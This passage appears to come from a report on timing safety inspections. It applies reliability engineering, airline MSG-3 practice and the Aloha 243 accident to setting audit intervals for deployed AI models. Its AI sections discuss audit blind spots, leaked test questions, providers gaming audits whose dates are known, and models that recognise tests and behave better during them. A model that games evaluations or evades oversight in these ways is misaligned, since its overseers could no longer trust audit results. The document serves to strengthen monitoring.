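| Meaning of "80 percent" | Unavailable fraction, tests every 0.1 years | Unavailable fraction, tests every 0.05 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each test has an 80 percent chance of finding any failure, independently of earlier tests | 0.75% | 0.38% |
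| Every test can reveal the same 80 percent of failures | 2.4% | 2.2% |

The two meanings of missing half the failures change the cheapest interval in opposite directions. For the 500,000-dollar audit in the earlier example, the best interval was 27 days. If each audit has an independent 50 percent chance of finding a failure, the best interval drops to about 16 days, because a repeat audit may catch what the last one missed. If all the audits can reveal only the same half of the failures, it rises to about 38 days, because each audit costs as much as before but can reveal only half as many failures. An auditor who knows only that the audits miss half the failures therefore cannot tell whether to audit more or less often.

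Complete tests are not always possible. Gabriel, Hildebrandt and Menck (2016), in *PFD Calculation Considering Imperfect Proof Tests*, point out that creating a dangerous condition in a chemical plant to test its safety equipment is often impractical or unsafe. Such plants typically run their regular tests every one to three years, but wait 15 to 20 years for the overhaul or replacement that removes the failures those tests miss. If the regular test comes every two years and detects 90 percent of failures (its coverage), and the overhaul comes after 20 years, the 10 percent that the test misses cause slightly more unavailability than the 90 percent it detects. Yet manufacturers rarely publish coverage figures, and Merten (2025), in *Safety*, a trade article for engineers, says coverage is often misunderstood or overlooked.

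### Blind spots in AI audits

A fixed set of questions can have the same weakness as the partial valve test. If an audit consists of 1,000 harmful requests in English, each in a new conversation, it does not test whether the model still refuses in Thai, after fifty friendly messages, or with a user's stored memories loaded. Running the audit every day only gives a more precise estimate of how the model handles those English requests. OpenAI's release tests for the flattering version of GPT-4o did not measure sycophancy.

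Failures that audits cannot detect can greatly increase the time a model spends in a failed state. In the 27-day example, with perfect audits, the model was in a failed state about 1.9 percent of the time. Suppose instead that the audits can reveal only 80 percent of failures and the others last until the developer retires the model after two years. The model would then be in a failed state about 11 percent of the time, and even continuous testing with the same questions would leave the figure above 9 percent. Adding a broader audit every six months that found the remaining failures would reduce the 11 percent to about 4 percent. The developer would therefore benefit more from spending extra testing money on a different kind of test than on repeating the same one more often.

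The 80 percent figure is an assumption, and it would be difficult to measure. Rausand and Lundteigen take the weights for their valve partly from handbooks of recorded equipment failures. An AI developer has much less evidence to use, and a list of the failures its audits have found will leave out the ones they cannot find.

Hiring more evaluators helps only if they miss different failures. Suppose five evaluators each miss 20 percent of failures. If their misses are independent, all five will miss about one failure in 3,000. If they all use the same public benchmark, or the same AI model to grade the answers, they may all miss the same 20 percent.

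Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, describes a similar limit for AI reasoning. A developer who wants to know whether an early step in a chain of reasoning was good can let the model continue from it many times and see how often the final answer is right. If the outcomes have a correlation of ρ with one another, any number of attempts is worth at most 1/ρ independent ones. The usual formula for the effective number of n correlated results is

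n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

At a correlation of ρ = 0.5, ten results are worth 1.8 independent ones, and a thousand are worth slightly less than two. The formula describes the precision of an average, so it only roughly indicates the chance that every evaluator misses a failure. If a model can recognise tests and behaves better in them, misses will be strongly correlated across all the recognisable tests, and given the limit Emadi describes, running more of them would probably add little.

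### Whether different methods miss different failures

An auditor can try to make misses less correlated by varying the methods. People can write new attacks, automated tools can search for unusual phrasings, monitors can sample real conversations, and interpretability researchers can examine activity inside the model. Examining internal activity might reveal a failure that no prepared question brings out, because it does not require the model to give a bad answer during the test.

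Experiments by Wang and colleagues provide some evidence for this. In a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, the "toxic persona" feature responded to a problem that their 44 questions had missed. However, this was a single model, and the researchers had chosen the feature because it was connected with misalignment they already knew about. Other behaviour tests also found the problem, so the example supports varying inspections in general as much as it supports looking at internals.

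Planting failures would give better evidence. A developer could make 50 copies of a model, give each a different hidden failure, and have separate teams test them with different methods. Suppose the behaviour tests miss 10 of the 50 and the internal checks miss 15. If the misses were independent, about 3 failures would escape both methods. If 9 escape both, adding the internal checks raises the number of failures found only from 40 to 41. Including unmodified copies would let the developer measure false alarms. The teams should also test each copy several times to distinguish failures that a method finds on a later attempt, which call for more frequent checks, from those it never finds, which call for another method.

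Planted failures may be easier to find than natural ones, especially if the people who plant them think like the people who look for them. Developers could therefore also record failures discovered during use, and rerun each audit method on the saved version of the model to see which methods would have caught them. Over time, this would give a rough estimate of the share of failures the methods catch, but only among failures that somebody eventually noticed.

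### False alarms

A test can also raise a false alarm. If 100 requests are tested and a single compliant answer raises an alarm, the test catches a model with a compliance rate of 1.5 percent 78 percent of the time. But it also raises an alarm 33 percent of the time on a model with a rate of 0.4 percent, which meets a 1 percent limit. Requiring more compliant answers before raising an alarm would reduce false alarms but increase misses. Only a larger or better test can reduce both. Grading mistakes add errors of both kinds, and even human raters disagree about some answers.

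False alarms matter more as checks become more frequent. Suppose 5 percent of tests on a sound model raise an alarm, and the model fails once every two years on average. Audits every 27 days produce about 0.7 false alarms a year and 0.5 real ones. Automated tests every 20 hours produce about 22 false alarms a year and the same 0.5 real ones. People who have seen 40 false alarms in a row may check the next alarm less carefully.

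In the drinks-carton example, Berrade, Cavalcante and Scarf calculate the best number of inspections before the safety device reaches its replacement age, which is around 4,000 hours in most of the cases below. This number falls as false alarms become more likely and rises as missed failures become more likely. When each inspection has a 0.2 probability of missing a failure, the best number falls from 11 with no false alarms to 5 when the false-alarm probability is 0.2, and to 4 when it is 0.4. When the false-alarm probability is held at 0.2, raising the miss probability from 0 to 0.6 raises the best number from 4 to 8.

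They also compare two responses to an alarm. The machine's manufacturer can send an engineer who confirms the fault before replacing the device, or the factory's own staff can replace it at once. With perfect inspections, the manufacturer's service costs about 25 percent more. When the probabilities of a miss and a false alarm both reach about 0.3, using the factory's own staff is no longer cheaper. One reason is that about a tenth of new devices are weak and fail early, so needless replacements sometimes replace a good device with a bad one.

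Berrade, Scarf and colleagues, in *Imperfect inspection and replacement of a system with a defective state*, find a more extreme result for motor switches on a railway's trains. Suppose a failure costs ten times as much as a replacement, and 13 percent of replacements are weak. With perfect inspections, the cheapest policy is to inspect every 42 days and replace the switch at the ninth inspection. If inspections wrongly condemn 20 percent of good switches and miss 20 percent of defective ones, the cheapest policy is to replace each switch after 137 days without inspecting it. The calculation assumes an average warning of 40 days, which the researchers chose arbitrarily because they had very little data on it.

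A hurried fix to an AI model is like a weak replacement part. Retraining the model in response to an alarm can introduce a new failure, and rolling it back undoes recent corrections. Repeating the test with fresh questions before changing anything usually takes little work, but it delays the response, and the developer may not have time for that if the warning is short.

### Checks that cause failures

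Some inspections damage what they inspect. Mathematical models from 1960 and 1962 already allowed for the stress of an inspection causing a failure, according to *Further Approximate Optimum Inspection Intervals* (Leung, 2005). Inspectors often use a lever to turn the Brazilian valves, for example, and the extra force can damage the mechanism.

Alberti and colleagues estimated with the company's engineers that an inspection damages a good valve 5 percent of the time and misses a defective one 30 percent of the time. At those rates, the cheapest policy is to replace the valve's mechanism about every nine months and never inspect it. If inspections caused damage only 3 percent of the time, the cheapest policy would be to inspect about every two months and replace the mechanism after a little over three years. Preventing all the damage would lower the total cost by 43 percent, while catching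 every defect would lower it by only 3 percent. These figures depend on the engineers' judgement because the company had no reliable measurements of the damage.

A test at a nuclear power station can cause the kind of disturbance that the safety equipment is there to handle. In *Including Test Errors in Evaluating Surveillance Test Intervals*, Kim, Martorell and colleagues studied a quarterly test of the valves that close a reactor's main steam lines. They estimated that 6.7 percent of these tests trigger a disturbance that shuts the reactor down or requires a shutdown. Each disturbance slightly raises the risk of damage to the reactor core. The combined risk from these disturbances and from failures that build up between tests is lowest when operators run the test about every 54 days. If they run it more often, the disturbances add more risk than the failures do. At least one plant was running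 the test every two weeks.

An AI audit can make its own test questions less useful for later audits. Public benchmarks can end up in the web pages that developers use for training. Private questions can also leak if an auditor sends them through a product whose provider trains on users' conversations. The model may then learn to refuse those particular questions while remaining willing to answer similar ones. A less serious problem is that an assistant that stores memories may keep notes from the test conversations, even though the audit doesn't change the model's weights. Auditors can avoid this by testing a copy.

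Repeated use would then lower the detection probability. If it starts at 0.9 and each use of the same questions reduces it by a fifth (an illustrative figure), it is about 0.1 after ten uses. Weekly audits would bring it to that level in ten weeks, compared with ten months for monthly audits. Auditors can limit this decline by writing fresh questions for each audit and including some old ones for comparison. If a model does much better on the old questions than on equally difficult new ones, the old ones have probably leaked.

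### Fixed or random dates

All the calculations with evenly spaced checks assume that the timing of failures doesn't depend on the schedule. This holds for a worn valve or a bad update, but it may not hold when a provider knows an outside auditor's dates. The provider could strengthen its filters for the week of the audit, or delay a risky release until the day after.

Game theorists began to study this problem in the 1960s while planning inspections for arms control treaties. In a simple version, an inspector can visit a country once, in either January or February, and can catch a violation only in the month it happens. The country gains 1 from a violation that goes unnoticed and loses 1 if the inspector catches it. It knows whether the inspector came in January before it decides what to do in February. If the country knows the inspection date in advance, it violates the treaty in the other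 month and gains 1.

The inspector's best strategy is to visit in January with probability 1/3 and otherwise in February. Waiting is more likely because nothing deters the country from cheating once the visit is over. If the country cheats in January, it gains 1 with probability 2/3 and loses 1 with probability 1/3, so its average gain is 1/3. If it waits, then with probability 1/3 the inspector has already come and it can cheat safely in February; otherwise it knows the inspector is coming and obeys the treaty. Its average gain is again 1/3, a third of what it could get if it knew the date of the visit in advance. If the country loses 10 instead of 1 when caught, the best probability of a January visit falls to 1/12, and so does the country's average gain.

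With many checks over a long period, the simplest unpredictable schedule has a constant chance of a check each day, so nobody can identify a safe period, even just after a check. However, failures with no strategic cause stay hidden twice as long on average as they would with equally frequent, evenly spaced checks, because random gaps vary in length and a failure is more likely to begin in a long gap than in a short one. With an average gap of 30 days, there is a 5 percent chance at any moment that the next check is more than 90 days away.

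| Schedule, with an average of one perfect check per T | Mean hidden time for failures at random moments | When an inspected party can be sure that no check is coming |
|---|---|---|
| Every T exactly | 0.5T | From each check until the next |
| One check at a random moment in each period of length T | 0.58T | From each check until the period ends |
| Constant random rate | T | Never |

The middle schedule is only slightly worse at catching ordinary failures, but a provider audited on the 3rd of the month knows it won't be audited again until at least the 1st of the next. A developer testing its own model for bad updates has little reason to randomise. An outside auditor could combine regular tests with a few unannounced ones at random times, sent through ordinary customer accounts. Random timing gives no protection if the provider can recognise the auditor's requests, because it can then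 treat them differently on any date.

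## How airlines set inspection intervals

Airlines need an interval for every scheduled maintenance task before a new type of aircraft carries passengers, when nobody has yet measured its failure rates or warning intervals. Airlines and manufacturers work out the task intervals with a procedure called MSG-3, named after the Maintenance Steering Group, the committee that wrote the first version for the Boeing 747 in 1968. MSG-3 replaced the second version in 1980. According to a notice from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, MSG-3 analyses an aircraft's functions instead of its components.

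### One valve, from function to approval

*Failure-Finding Frequency for a Repairable System subject to Hidden Failures* (Lienhardt, Hugues and colleagues) uses a pressure relief valve to illustrate a method for timing checks at Airbus. The same example can show how MSG-3 works.

The analysis starts with the valve's function, which is to open when the pressure in a line goes above a set value. The functional failure is that it stays shut. Opening too early would be a different functional failure, with its own analysis. Staying shut has no effect until the pressure rises, and then the line may burst. The crew would not notice the failure during their normal duties, so the analysts class it as hidden. If a burst line could endanger the aircraft, the failure belongs to category 8, which covers hidden failures that affect safety. Category 5 covers safety failures that the crew would notice, and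 the other three categories cover failures that only cost money or disrupt flights.

The analysts then consider the possible tasks, from the easiest and cheapest to the most expensive. Gdalevitch lists five kinds. The answers for the valve are illustrative, but the last two follow from Lienhardt and colleagues' assumption that its failure rate does not depend on age.

| Task | Does it suit the valve? |
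|---|---|
| Lubrication or servicing | Only if the valve sticks for lack of it |
| Operational or visual check | Yes, because raising the pressure shows whether the valve opens |
| Inspection or functional check | Yes, if the opening pressure drifts before the valve fails |
| Restoration at an age limit | No |
| Discard at an age limit | No |

If no task made a category 8 failure acceptably unlikely, the manufacturer would have to redesign the system. Here the operational check is sufficient, but it still needs an interval.

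Lienhardt and colleagues choose the interval that minimises the cost of checks and repairs, subject to a limit on the chance that an overpressure meets a failed valve. Let λ be the failure rate of the valve and δ the rate at which overpressures occur. If both are constant, the chance of getting through an interval of length I without such an event is

P = e^(−λI) + [λ/(δ − λ)] × (e^(−λI) − e^(−δI))

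The first term is the chance that the valve works throughout the interval. The second is the chance that it fails but no overpressure follows before the next check. Suppose the valve fails once in 100,000 flight hours on average and an overpressure occurs once in 20,000. With checks every 5,000 hours, the chance of a dangerous event in one interval is about 0.6 percent. With checks every 10,000 hours, it is 2.1 percent, nearly four times as high, because the valve has more time to fail and an overpressure has more time to follow. An airline that accepts a 0.5 percent chance per interval could check the valve about every 4,700 hours.

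Lienhardt and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 40 percent of the ways a complex industrial system can fail are hidden, and that up to a third of its maintenance tasks are checks for hidden failures.

Engineers from the manufacturer, the airlines and the regulators do this analysis in working groups, normally one each for systems, structures, electronics, engines and the zones of the aircraft. Airline representatives chair the groups and the steering committee that reviews their results. The FAA's *Maintenance Review Boards, Maintenance Type Boards, and Original Equipment Manufacturer/Type Certificate Holder* (2024) describes the last step, in which the Maintenance Review Board, made up only of the regulator's staff, approves a report of the minimum tasks and intervals by the first delivery. The manufacturer must also show that mechanics can carry out the safety tasks. Each airline then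 bases its own programme on the report, and it can't delete any task in categories 5 and 8.

The report keeps changing after that. In *Maintenance Review Board Report Airbus A320* (2022), the European regulator EASA approved revision 25 of the report for that family of aircraft.

### Grouping tasks into checks

Airlines group tasks with similar intervals into packages called letter checks, so that an aircraft doesn't have to go into the hangar separately for each task. In an example from Nowlan and Heap, an aircraft has an A check every 125 flight hours, a B check every 900 and a C check every 3,600. Each larger check includes the smaller ones that are due. Airlines can do A checks at several airports, B checks at a few large stations, and C checks only at the main base.

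Grouping makes some tasks more frequent than necessary. In the example, the seventh A check comes at 875 hours and the eighth comes with the B check at 900, only 25 hours later. Over 3,600 hours the aircraft gets 32 A checks when 28 would have been enough. The airline accepts the extra work because grouping makes hangar visits more efficient.

### Starting without failure data

Nowlan and Heap deliberately make the first intervals short, scheduling the first inspection of each important part of the structure at only a fraction of the age at which they expect any deterioration. Age exploration mainly involves thoroughly inspecting the first few aircraft to reach the age set for that inspection and documenting the findings. If these aircraft show no deterioration, the airline usually lengthens the starting interval for the rest of the fleet. If they do, it learns of the problem before the younger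 aircraft reach the same age.

The method depends on aircraft having different ages. A manufacturer delivers one to four a month to an airline, so the oldest can be years older than the newest. Armed forces, whose aircraft fly less, sometimes create this gap deliberately by using the first few aircraft heavily. Nowlan and Heap warn that relying on so few aircraft is a serious drawback.

Airlines learn about engines and other systems in different ways. An engine comes into the workshop regularly for repairs, and mechanics can inspect its other parts while it is open. Hydraulic or electrical units fail often, usually without danger, so the airline can wait for failures and count them. After several years, the airline may find that it can drop some tasks because they never detect anything, and that other items need tasks nobody had thought of.

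### Resnikoff's problem

Planners cannot set inspection intervals for the most dangerous failures by counting how often they happen. Howard Resnikoff, who wrote a mathematical companion to Nowlan and Heap's manual, pointed out that planners can get statistics on fatal failures only from the accidents that the programme is supposed to prevent. The programme would already have failed by the time there were enough accidents to estimate a rate.

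Evidence from flying without accidents also accumulates slowly. To show with 95 percent confidence that a certain failure happens less than once in 10 million flights, a fleet needs about 30 million flights without that failure. If 500 aircraft each make five flights a day, that takes 33 years.

Reliability-centered maintenance avoids the problem by collecting statistics on potential failures instead. Nowlan and Heap illustrate this with the Pratt & Whitney JT4 engine. About a year after it entered service, two engines failed dangerously within three months because their turbine blades had worn. United Airlines began frequent inspections for loose blades and removed many engines that had them. No engine failed this way again, so there were only two functional failures to study. But the airline could use the removals to tell how common loose blades were and whether a redesigned blade fixed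 them. As more engines received the new blade, the removals fell to zero, and the airline ended the inspections about three years after the first failures.

Tests can also replace accidents as a source of data. Under the UK Ministry of Defence's definition, age exploration uses controlled tests and analysis of chance events for safety-critical items, but can rely on experience in service for other items.

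When inspections can't detect that a part is about to fail, an airline may be able to make it fail somewhere safer. Compressor disks in one type of engine were breaking early in their service lives, and no inspection could identify the weak ones. The stress on a disk was greatest when the pilot first applied take-off power to the cold engine, so the airline required pilots to hold the brakes at the end of the runway and apply full power before moving. Several disks broke on the ground during this procedure, at considerable expense.

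### Cracks that grow slowly enough to find

Engineers can often calculate the warning interval for an aircraft's metal structure. In 1978 US rules began to require *damage tolerance*, which means that a cracked structure must stay strong enough until an inspection finds the crack. Engineers use fracture physics to predict how quickly a crack grows under the loads of each flight.

The UK Ministry of Defence calls the time at which a crack first becomes detectable the *crack detection threshold*. The *critical crack length* is the length at which the part can no longer bear 80 percent of the maximum load it was designed to withstand. The warning interval is the time between the crack becoming detectable and reaching its critical length. MSG-3 sets the part's age at its first inspection and the interval between later inspections. The first inspection can come late because cracks take time to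 start.

Suppose a crack takes 20,000 flights to grow from detectable to critical. Engineers divide this number by a safety factor to get the inspection interval, so a factor of 3 gives an interval of about 6,700 flights.

The factor allows for missed cracks and for errors in the predicted growth. To see how much it helps, suppose that a crack grows exponentially from 2 mm to a critical 50 mm, and that an inspector finds a crack of length a mm with probability 1 − e^(−a/6), an illustrative *detection curve*. The inspector then finds 28 percent of cracks at 2 mm and 81 percent at 10 mm. In the worst case, an inspector has just missed the crack at 2 mm. The table shows the chance that all later inspections miss it too, if the misses are independent.

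| Safety factor | Interval | Crack length at later inspections | Chance that all of them miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 flights | 10 mm | 19% |
| 3 | 6,700 flights | 6 and 17 mm | 2% |
| 4 | 5,000 flights | 4, 10 and 22 mm | 0.2% |

If the crack grows twice as fast as predicted, a factor of 3 still leaves one inspection before the crack becomes critical, while a factor of 2 leaves none. At that inspection, the crack is 17 mm long and the inspector has about a 6 percent chance of missing it.

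### The Aloha accident

On 28 April 1988, an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 was flying between two Hawaiian islands at 24,000 feet when about 18 feet of its upper fuselage tore away. The pilots landed the plane, but a flight attendant was swept overboard and died, and eight other people were seriously injured. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in *Aloha Airlines, Flight 243, Boeing 737-200, N73711* that the airline's maintenance programme had failed to detect damage along a joint in the fuselage.

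According to the FAA's *Boeing 737-200*, an adhesive was supposed to carry the force of the cabin pressure between the overlapping panels of the fuselage. In places the adhesive came loose and the rivets carried the force instead, which started small cracks at many neighbouring rivet holes.

Aloha scheduled its inspections by flight hours, but cracks in a fuselage grow mainly with the number of flights, since each one pressurises the cabin. The airline gave each aircraft a full structural inspection, called a D check, every 15,000 flight hours, while Boeing recommended one every 20,000. Boeing had assumed 1.5 flights an hour, but the NTSB (1989) told the airline in a letter that its aircraft made about three. Aloha's interval therefore allowed about 45,000 flights between inspections, compared with about 30,000 under Boeing's assumptions.

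Corrosion continues while an aircraft is parked, so inspection intervals also had to be set in calendar time. Aloha took eight years to complete a D check, which was within Boeing's assumptions, but the NTSB considered it too long to catch corrosion early. The airline had also split the check into 52 packages and did parts of them overnight, so nobody assessed the whole aircraft at once. It usually had no spare aircraft, and the mechanics knew that each aircraft they worked on had to fly the next morning.

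A shorter interval would not have helped with inspections as poor as the one Aloha made in November 1987. The FAA had ordered airlines to examine certain joints on older 737s, and Aloha's inspectors found and repaired some cracks. After the accident, a laboratory found many more along one of the inspected joints. Investigators counted marks in the metal and worked out that five of these cracks had been about 0.09 to 0.13 inches long at the time of the inspection. Aloha's equipment could reliably detect cracks longer than 0.08 inches, so the inspectors had either skipped the test or done it badly.

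The five cracks had grown by less than 0.02 inches in the 2,624 flights since then, slowly enough to leave plenty of time to find them. Two inspectors had checked the joint separately and both missed the cracks, so the misses were probably not statistically independent, as the crack calculation requires them to be. According to the NTSB, an inspector might miss such cracks because the order called for a close look at about 1,300 rivets, from scaffolding and sometimes on ropes, and someone who has seen hundreds of sound rivets starts to expect the next one to be sound. The inspector who found the cracks that Aloha repaired had received two hours of formal training in the technique.

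The accident started elsewhere, probably at a joint that Boeing had recommended inspecting but the FAA's order did not cover. Aloha had already found a 7.5-inch crack along the same joint on another of its 737s. An FAA employee testified that the agency had chosen the joints that its statistics showed were most likely to crack, and had also considered how much work the inspections would take.

Boeing's damage-tolerance programme for older 737s left out the fuselage skin. Engineers expected a long crack to stop at reinforcing straps, so that a flap of skin would open and release the pressure gradually. Such damage would be obvious without a special inspection. Several tests and the fleet's history seemed to support this, but the engineers had not allowed for many small cracks suddenly joining up. A growth calculation for a single crack can predict thousands of flights of warning when the real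 structure gives much less.

Aloha's aircraft were accumulating flights faster than any other operator's, so the rest of the industry could have learned from them. According to Flight Safety Australia's *Aloha 243*, Boeing had recommended complete structural inspections of at least four aircraft with many flights. Boeing had also evaluated Aloha's programme and noted the poor condition of the airline's most heavily used aircraft, but it preferred to discuss the findings only with Aloha, and the FAA's inspector had no access to them. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1989), a letter to the FAA, says that Aloha's pilots and mechanics had come to accept signs of corrosion as normal.

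The Los Angeles Times' *Probers Blame Aloha Airline in Fatal Accident* reports that the board reached its decision by a vote of 4 to 1 and criticized the FAA and Boeing as well as the airline. The rules that followed require manufacturers to show, through full-scale fatigue tests, that this kind of cracking will not occur within an aircraft's planned life.

### Inspections after unusual events

Regular intervals don't suit damage that happens in an instant, so MSG-3 considers accidental damage to a structure separately from fatigue and corrosion. Mechanics inspect an aircraft after an event that could cause such damage, even if the last routine check was the day before. After a lightning strike, they look for burns where the current entered and left the aircraft, and check the electrical systems. After a hard landing, they check the landing gear and the structure around it.

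The counterpart for a model is an *event-triggered audit*, which follows a change or an incident. It works only if someone knows about the event. Pilots report hard landings, and many aircraft also record them, but a customer whose provider replaces a model without notice may have no sign of the change.

### Whether copies of a model form a fleet

Airlines can learn from experience because an aircraft type keeps much the same design for decades. What an inspector finds in a ten-year-old aircraft is useful for younger aircraft of the same type when they reach that age. When a manufacturer redesigns a part, engineers analyse it again and begin a new period of age exploration. An update to an AI model may be a redesign of this kind. DeepSeek, for example, released a new version under the name deepseek-chat about every two months, which left little time to learn about each one. A developer could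 treat its update process as the fixed design and count failures per update across versions. This seems reasonable as long as the process stays the same, but a new reward signal or data source would make the old count less relevant.

Records are less of an obstacle, at least for developers. The Aloha investigators knew how many flights the aircraft had made and could work out how long a crack had been months earlier. A developer with saved versions of a model can do at least as well, but outsiders often can't tell which version they are using.

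The lack of a growth law is harder to overcome. Engineers can predict how a crack will grow from its length and the load, and they can test the prediction in a laboratory. Nobody has a comparable law for how a model's refusals weaken with further training. In the fine-tuning experiments described earlier, the same data and settings gave different results in different runs. The Aloha accident also suggests some caution about any future law, because engineers understood single cracks well, but the structure failed in another way.

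The comparison between aircraft parts and AI models is most likely to mislead on fleet size. Lienhardt and colleagues assume that failures across a fleet are independent. If 1,000 independent valves each work for a year without failing, the failure rate is below about 0.3 percent a year at 95 percent confidence. But 1,000 copies of a model that receive the same updates share their weights, so an update that weakened one would weaken them all. If none fails its safety requirement for a year, the copies provide only one model-year of evidence about how often updates cause failures, and that rate could still be as high as three a year.

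The copies do provide more evidence about other questions. They receive different requests, and if each answers 1,000 a day, a fault that affects one request in a million will come up about once a day, though someone still has to notice it. Copies that run on different servers can also have different faults, as some of Anthropic's did in 2025, and comparing their answers is a good way to find these differences.

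Aircraft can share faults too. Boeing used the same kind of joint in the first 291 aircraft of the 737 line, and nearly all of Aloha's 737s had visible damage along their joints. Airlines can still learn from the fleet because the aircraft reach the dangerous number of flights at different times. An update to an AI model can reach all copies within hours, leaving no older copy to learn from.

Developers can create a similar gap by releasing an update to a small share of users first. Those copies act as the oldest aircraft in the fleet, but the developer has to inspect them for the right failure. OpenAI did not check for flattery in its early trial of the update that made its model flatter users. To find out whether an update has weakened refusals, the developer would have to send harmful requests to the early copies itself.

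Fine-tuned variants are closer to a real fleet. Suppose 200 businesses each fine-tune the same base model on their own data. Some failures will come from the base model and affect all the variants, but others will depend on the data or on chance during training. If none of the 200 fails, that is fairly good evidence that this kind of fine-tuning rarely causes failures in that base model, but it is weak evidence about the next base model, which no one has observed. The formula given earlier for correlated results also implies that 200 variants with a correlation of 0.1 provide less evidence than ten independent ones.

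Setting audit intervals for AI models would also require someone to collect the audit results. Airlines and manufacturers must report certain defects to regulators, so a crack found in one country can lead to inspections in another. The Aloha Airlines accident showed that such a system can have gaps, and the NTSB asked for clearer rules about what companies should report. A reporting scheme for models would need to cover minor findings and audits that found nothing as well as serious incidents, each with a date and a model version, because calculating a failure rate requires a count of the exposure as well as of the failures.

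### Age exploration with little data

Airlines did not have these numbers at first either. Age exploration was designed for equipment with no failure history, and it consists mostly of rules for starting with short intervals, inspecting the units with the most operating time most closely, and changing the schedule as results come in. The FAA's 2024 guidance asks makers of small aircraft who use their own maintenance process to plan, before approval, how they will collect reports from operators, adjust intervals, respond to unexpected problems, and remove tasks that no longer help. None of this requires a known failure rate, and an AI developer could set up the same arrangements today.

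I think this reply is largely right about the procedure, but lengthening the intervals is more difficult.

An inspector who finds no cracks in the oldest aircraft has evidence that they still have some margin before failure. An audit of an AI model gives similar evidence only if it measures the margin. If the rate of harmful compliance stays near 0.4 percent over several audits, against a limit of 1 percent, that is a better reason to lengthen the interval between audits than a series of results recorded only as passes. Even then, a single bad update could use up the whole margin.

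How fast the evidence builds up also depends on how often a developer updates its model. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 updates cause a failure, a developer needs about 3,000 consecutive updates without a failure. This takes about 21 months at 430 updates every 90 days, but 500 years at six updates a year. A developer with infrequent updates therefore can't justify longer intervals this way and would do better to audit each update.

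Unlike airlines, developers can make a copy of a model fail without endangering anyone. The NTSB wanted manufacturers to fatigue-test aircraft to at least twice their expected service life. A developer could similarly train a copy through twice as many updates as it plans to make between audits, and test it at each step. This would ease Resnikoff's problem by providing statistics on dangerous failures without waiting for accidents. But a model that learns from its users will be trained on conversations that have not happened yet, and old conversations may not contain whatever causes the next failure. A developer that relies on such a test should therefore return to short audit intervals whenever its data or training method changes, as an airline does with inspections when it installs a redesigned part.

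## How long an evaluation of a deployed AI system stays informative

Calculating an inspection interval requires a failure rate. *Reliability of AI Agents*, an October 2026 working paper by Liu Zhang and Mark Esposito, provides the closest thing to a measured rate of safety failures in a deployed model.

Zhang and Esposito studied Zara, an AI agent that interviews job candidates by video for the recruitment company micro1. The company ran roughly 32,000 to 91,000 of these interviews a week during the study. Reviewers scored a sample of the recordings on nine aspects, such as delays, interruptions, and whether sound and picture stayed together, and Zhang and Esposito averaged the nine scores into an index. The 2,611 scored interviews came in 14 batches, about two weeks apart, from late March to late August 2026. Changes in the index are given in standard deviations (SD), where one SD is the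 typical spread of the index across individual interviews.

### A new reviewer can look like a worse agent

One reviewer scored interviews in every batch. A second joined on 21 May and scored about half of each later batch. The second reviewer's scores were on average 0.79 SD lower than the first's on interviews from the same batches. When a reviewer this strict scores half of a batch, the batch's average score falls by about 0.4 SD even if the agent has not changed.

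This hid most of the agent's improvement. Between 9 May and 10 August, the raw average rose by 0.13 SD, but Zhang and Esposito estimate a rise of 0.48 SD after adjusting for the new reviewer. Over the whole period, the adjusted index rose by 0.53 SD, while the raw scores had almost no trend.

The adjustment works because the two reviewers overlapped. They judged the same agent within each batch, so the average difference between their scores reflects how much stricter one was than the other, provided that neither got the harder interviews. The change in one reviewer's scores from one batch to the next then shows how the agent changed. If the reviewers had not overlapped, nobody could have known whether lower scores came from a stricter reviewer or a worse agent.

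A single correction for strictness would still have been wrong. The second reviewer was stricter than the first by 1.40 SD on delays but only 0.13 SD on conversation structure, and flagged fewer critical failures. The overall gap also varied between batches, from 0.53 to 0.90 SD, more than chance would explain. The first reviewer's scores alone show a similar improvement, which supports the adjusted figures. But if both reviewers had gradually become more lenient, the agent would have seemed to improve, and no one could have detected the mistake from these data.

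Many safety audits use an AI model to grade the answers, and that grader can change too. If its provider updates it between two audits, the measured rate of harmful compliance may change even if the audited model has not. An auditor can check for this more easily than micro1 could, because stored answers from the earlier audit stay the same. Grading them again with the current grader shows how much of the difference between the two audits comes from the grader.

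### From a drift rate to an interval

Zhang and Esposito's model is simple. Let θ_t be the agent's true reliability in week t. Then

θ_{t+1} = θ_t + g_t + η_t

Here g_t is the effect of changes that engineers make deliberately and record. The last term, η_t, covers everything else, such as unrecorded changes to settings, changes by the provider of the underlying model, and changes in who comes for an interview. It has mean zero and variance q, the *drift rate*. If an evaluation leaves uncertainty with variance P, the variance s weeks later is P + qs.

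For the index, they estimate that a week's unrecorded movement has a standard deviation of 0.086 (95 percent interval 0.041 to 0.180), so q is 0.086², or about 0.0074. This estimate leaves out the changes between batches on either side of micro1's three recorded releases. Including them lowers the standard deviation to 0.075, so the recorded releases do not explain most of the movement.

The largest change around a release was 0.20 SD, in April. Without further evaluations, the uncertainty about the agent's reliability would reach that size after about five weeks. By then the company could no longer tell whether a change as large as the one in April had happened. Because the drift rate is uncertain, this could take anywhere from 1 to 21 weeks.

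This horizon shows how quickly an evaluation loses its value as evidence, but the best time for the next one also depends on costs. Suppose that acting on an estimate that is wrong by x SD costs kx² dollars a week, where k is the *loss weight*. If an evaluation costs c and takes place every h weeks, the average cost per week is

c/h + k(P₀ + qh/2)

P₀ is the variance that remains just after an evaluation. If R is the sampling variance of one batch, then over many evaluations

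P₀ = [√((qh)² + 4qhR) − qh]/2

When R is small compared with qh, the drift that builds up over an interval, P₀ hardly depends on h. The best interval is then

h* = √(2c/(kq))

This has the same form as the square-root rule from the 1963 cost model, but here waiting is harmful because the owner's estimate gets worse, which leads to worse repair decisions.

Zhang and Esposito do not calculate h* because they could not observe c or k. To see how it works, assume that an evaluation costs 5,000 dollars and that k is 100,000 dollars a week per squared SD, so that an error of 0.2 SD costs 4,000 dollars a week. Then

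h* = √(2 × 5,000 / (100,000 × 0.0074)) ≈ 3.7 weeks

At this interval, evaluations and the errors caused by drift each cost about 1,360 dollars a week.

The assumed price is realistic. micro1 paid its reviewers 7,806 dollars a month for this work, or about 3,600 dollars per fortnightly batch, not counting engineers' time. The loss weight is much harder to know. It depends on how many interviews take place, what each failure costs, and how sharply failures increase as reliability falls. If the number of interviews doubled and nothing else changed, k would double and the best interval would shrink by about 30 percent.

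The next table shows how much the answers depend on the drift rate, with the same assumed costs.

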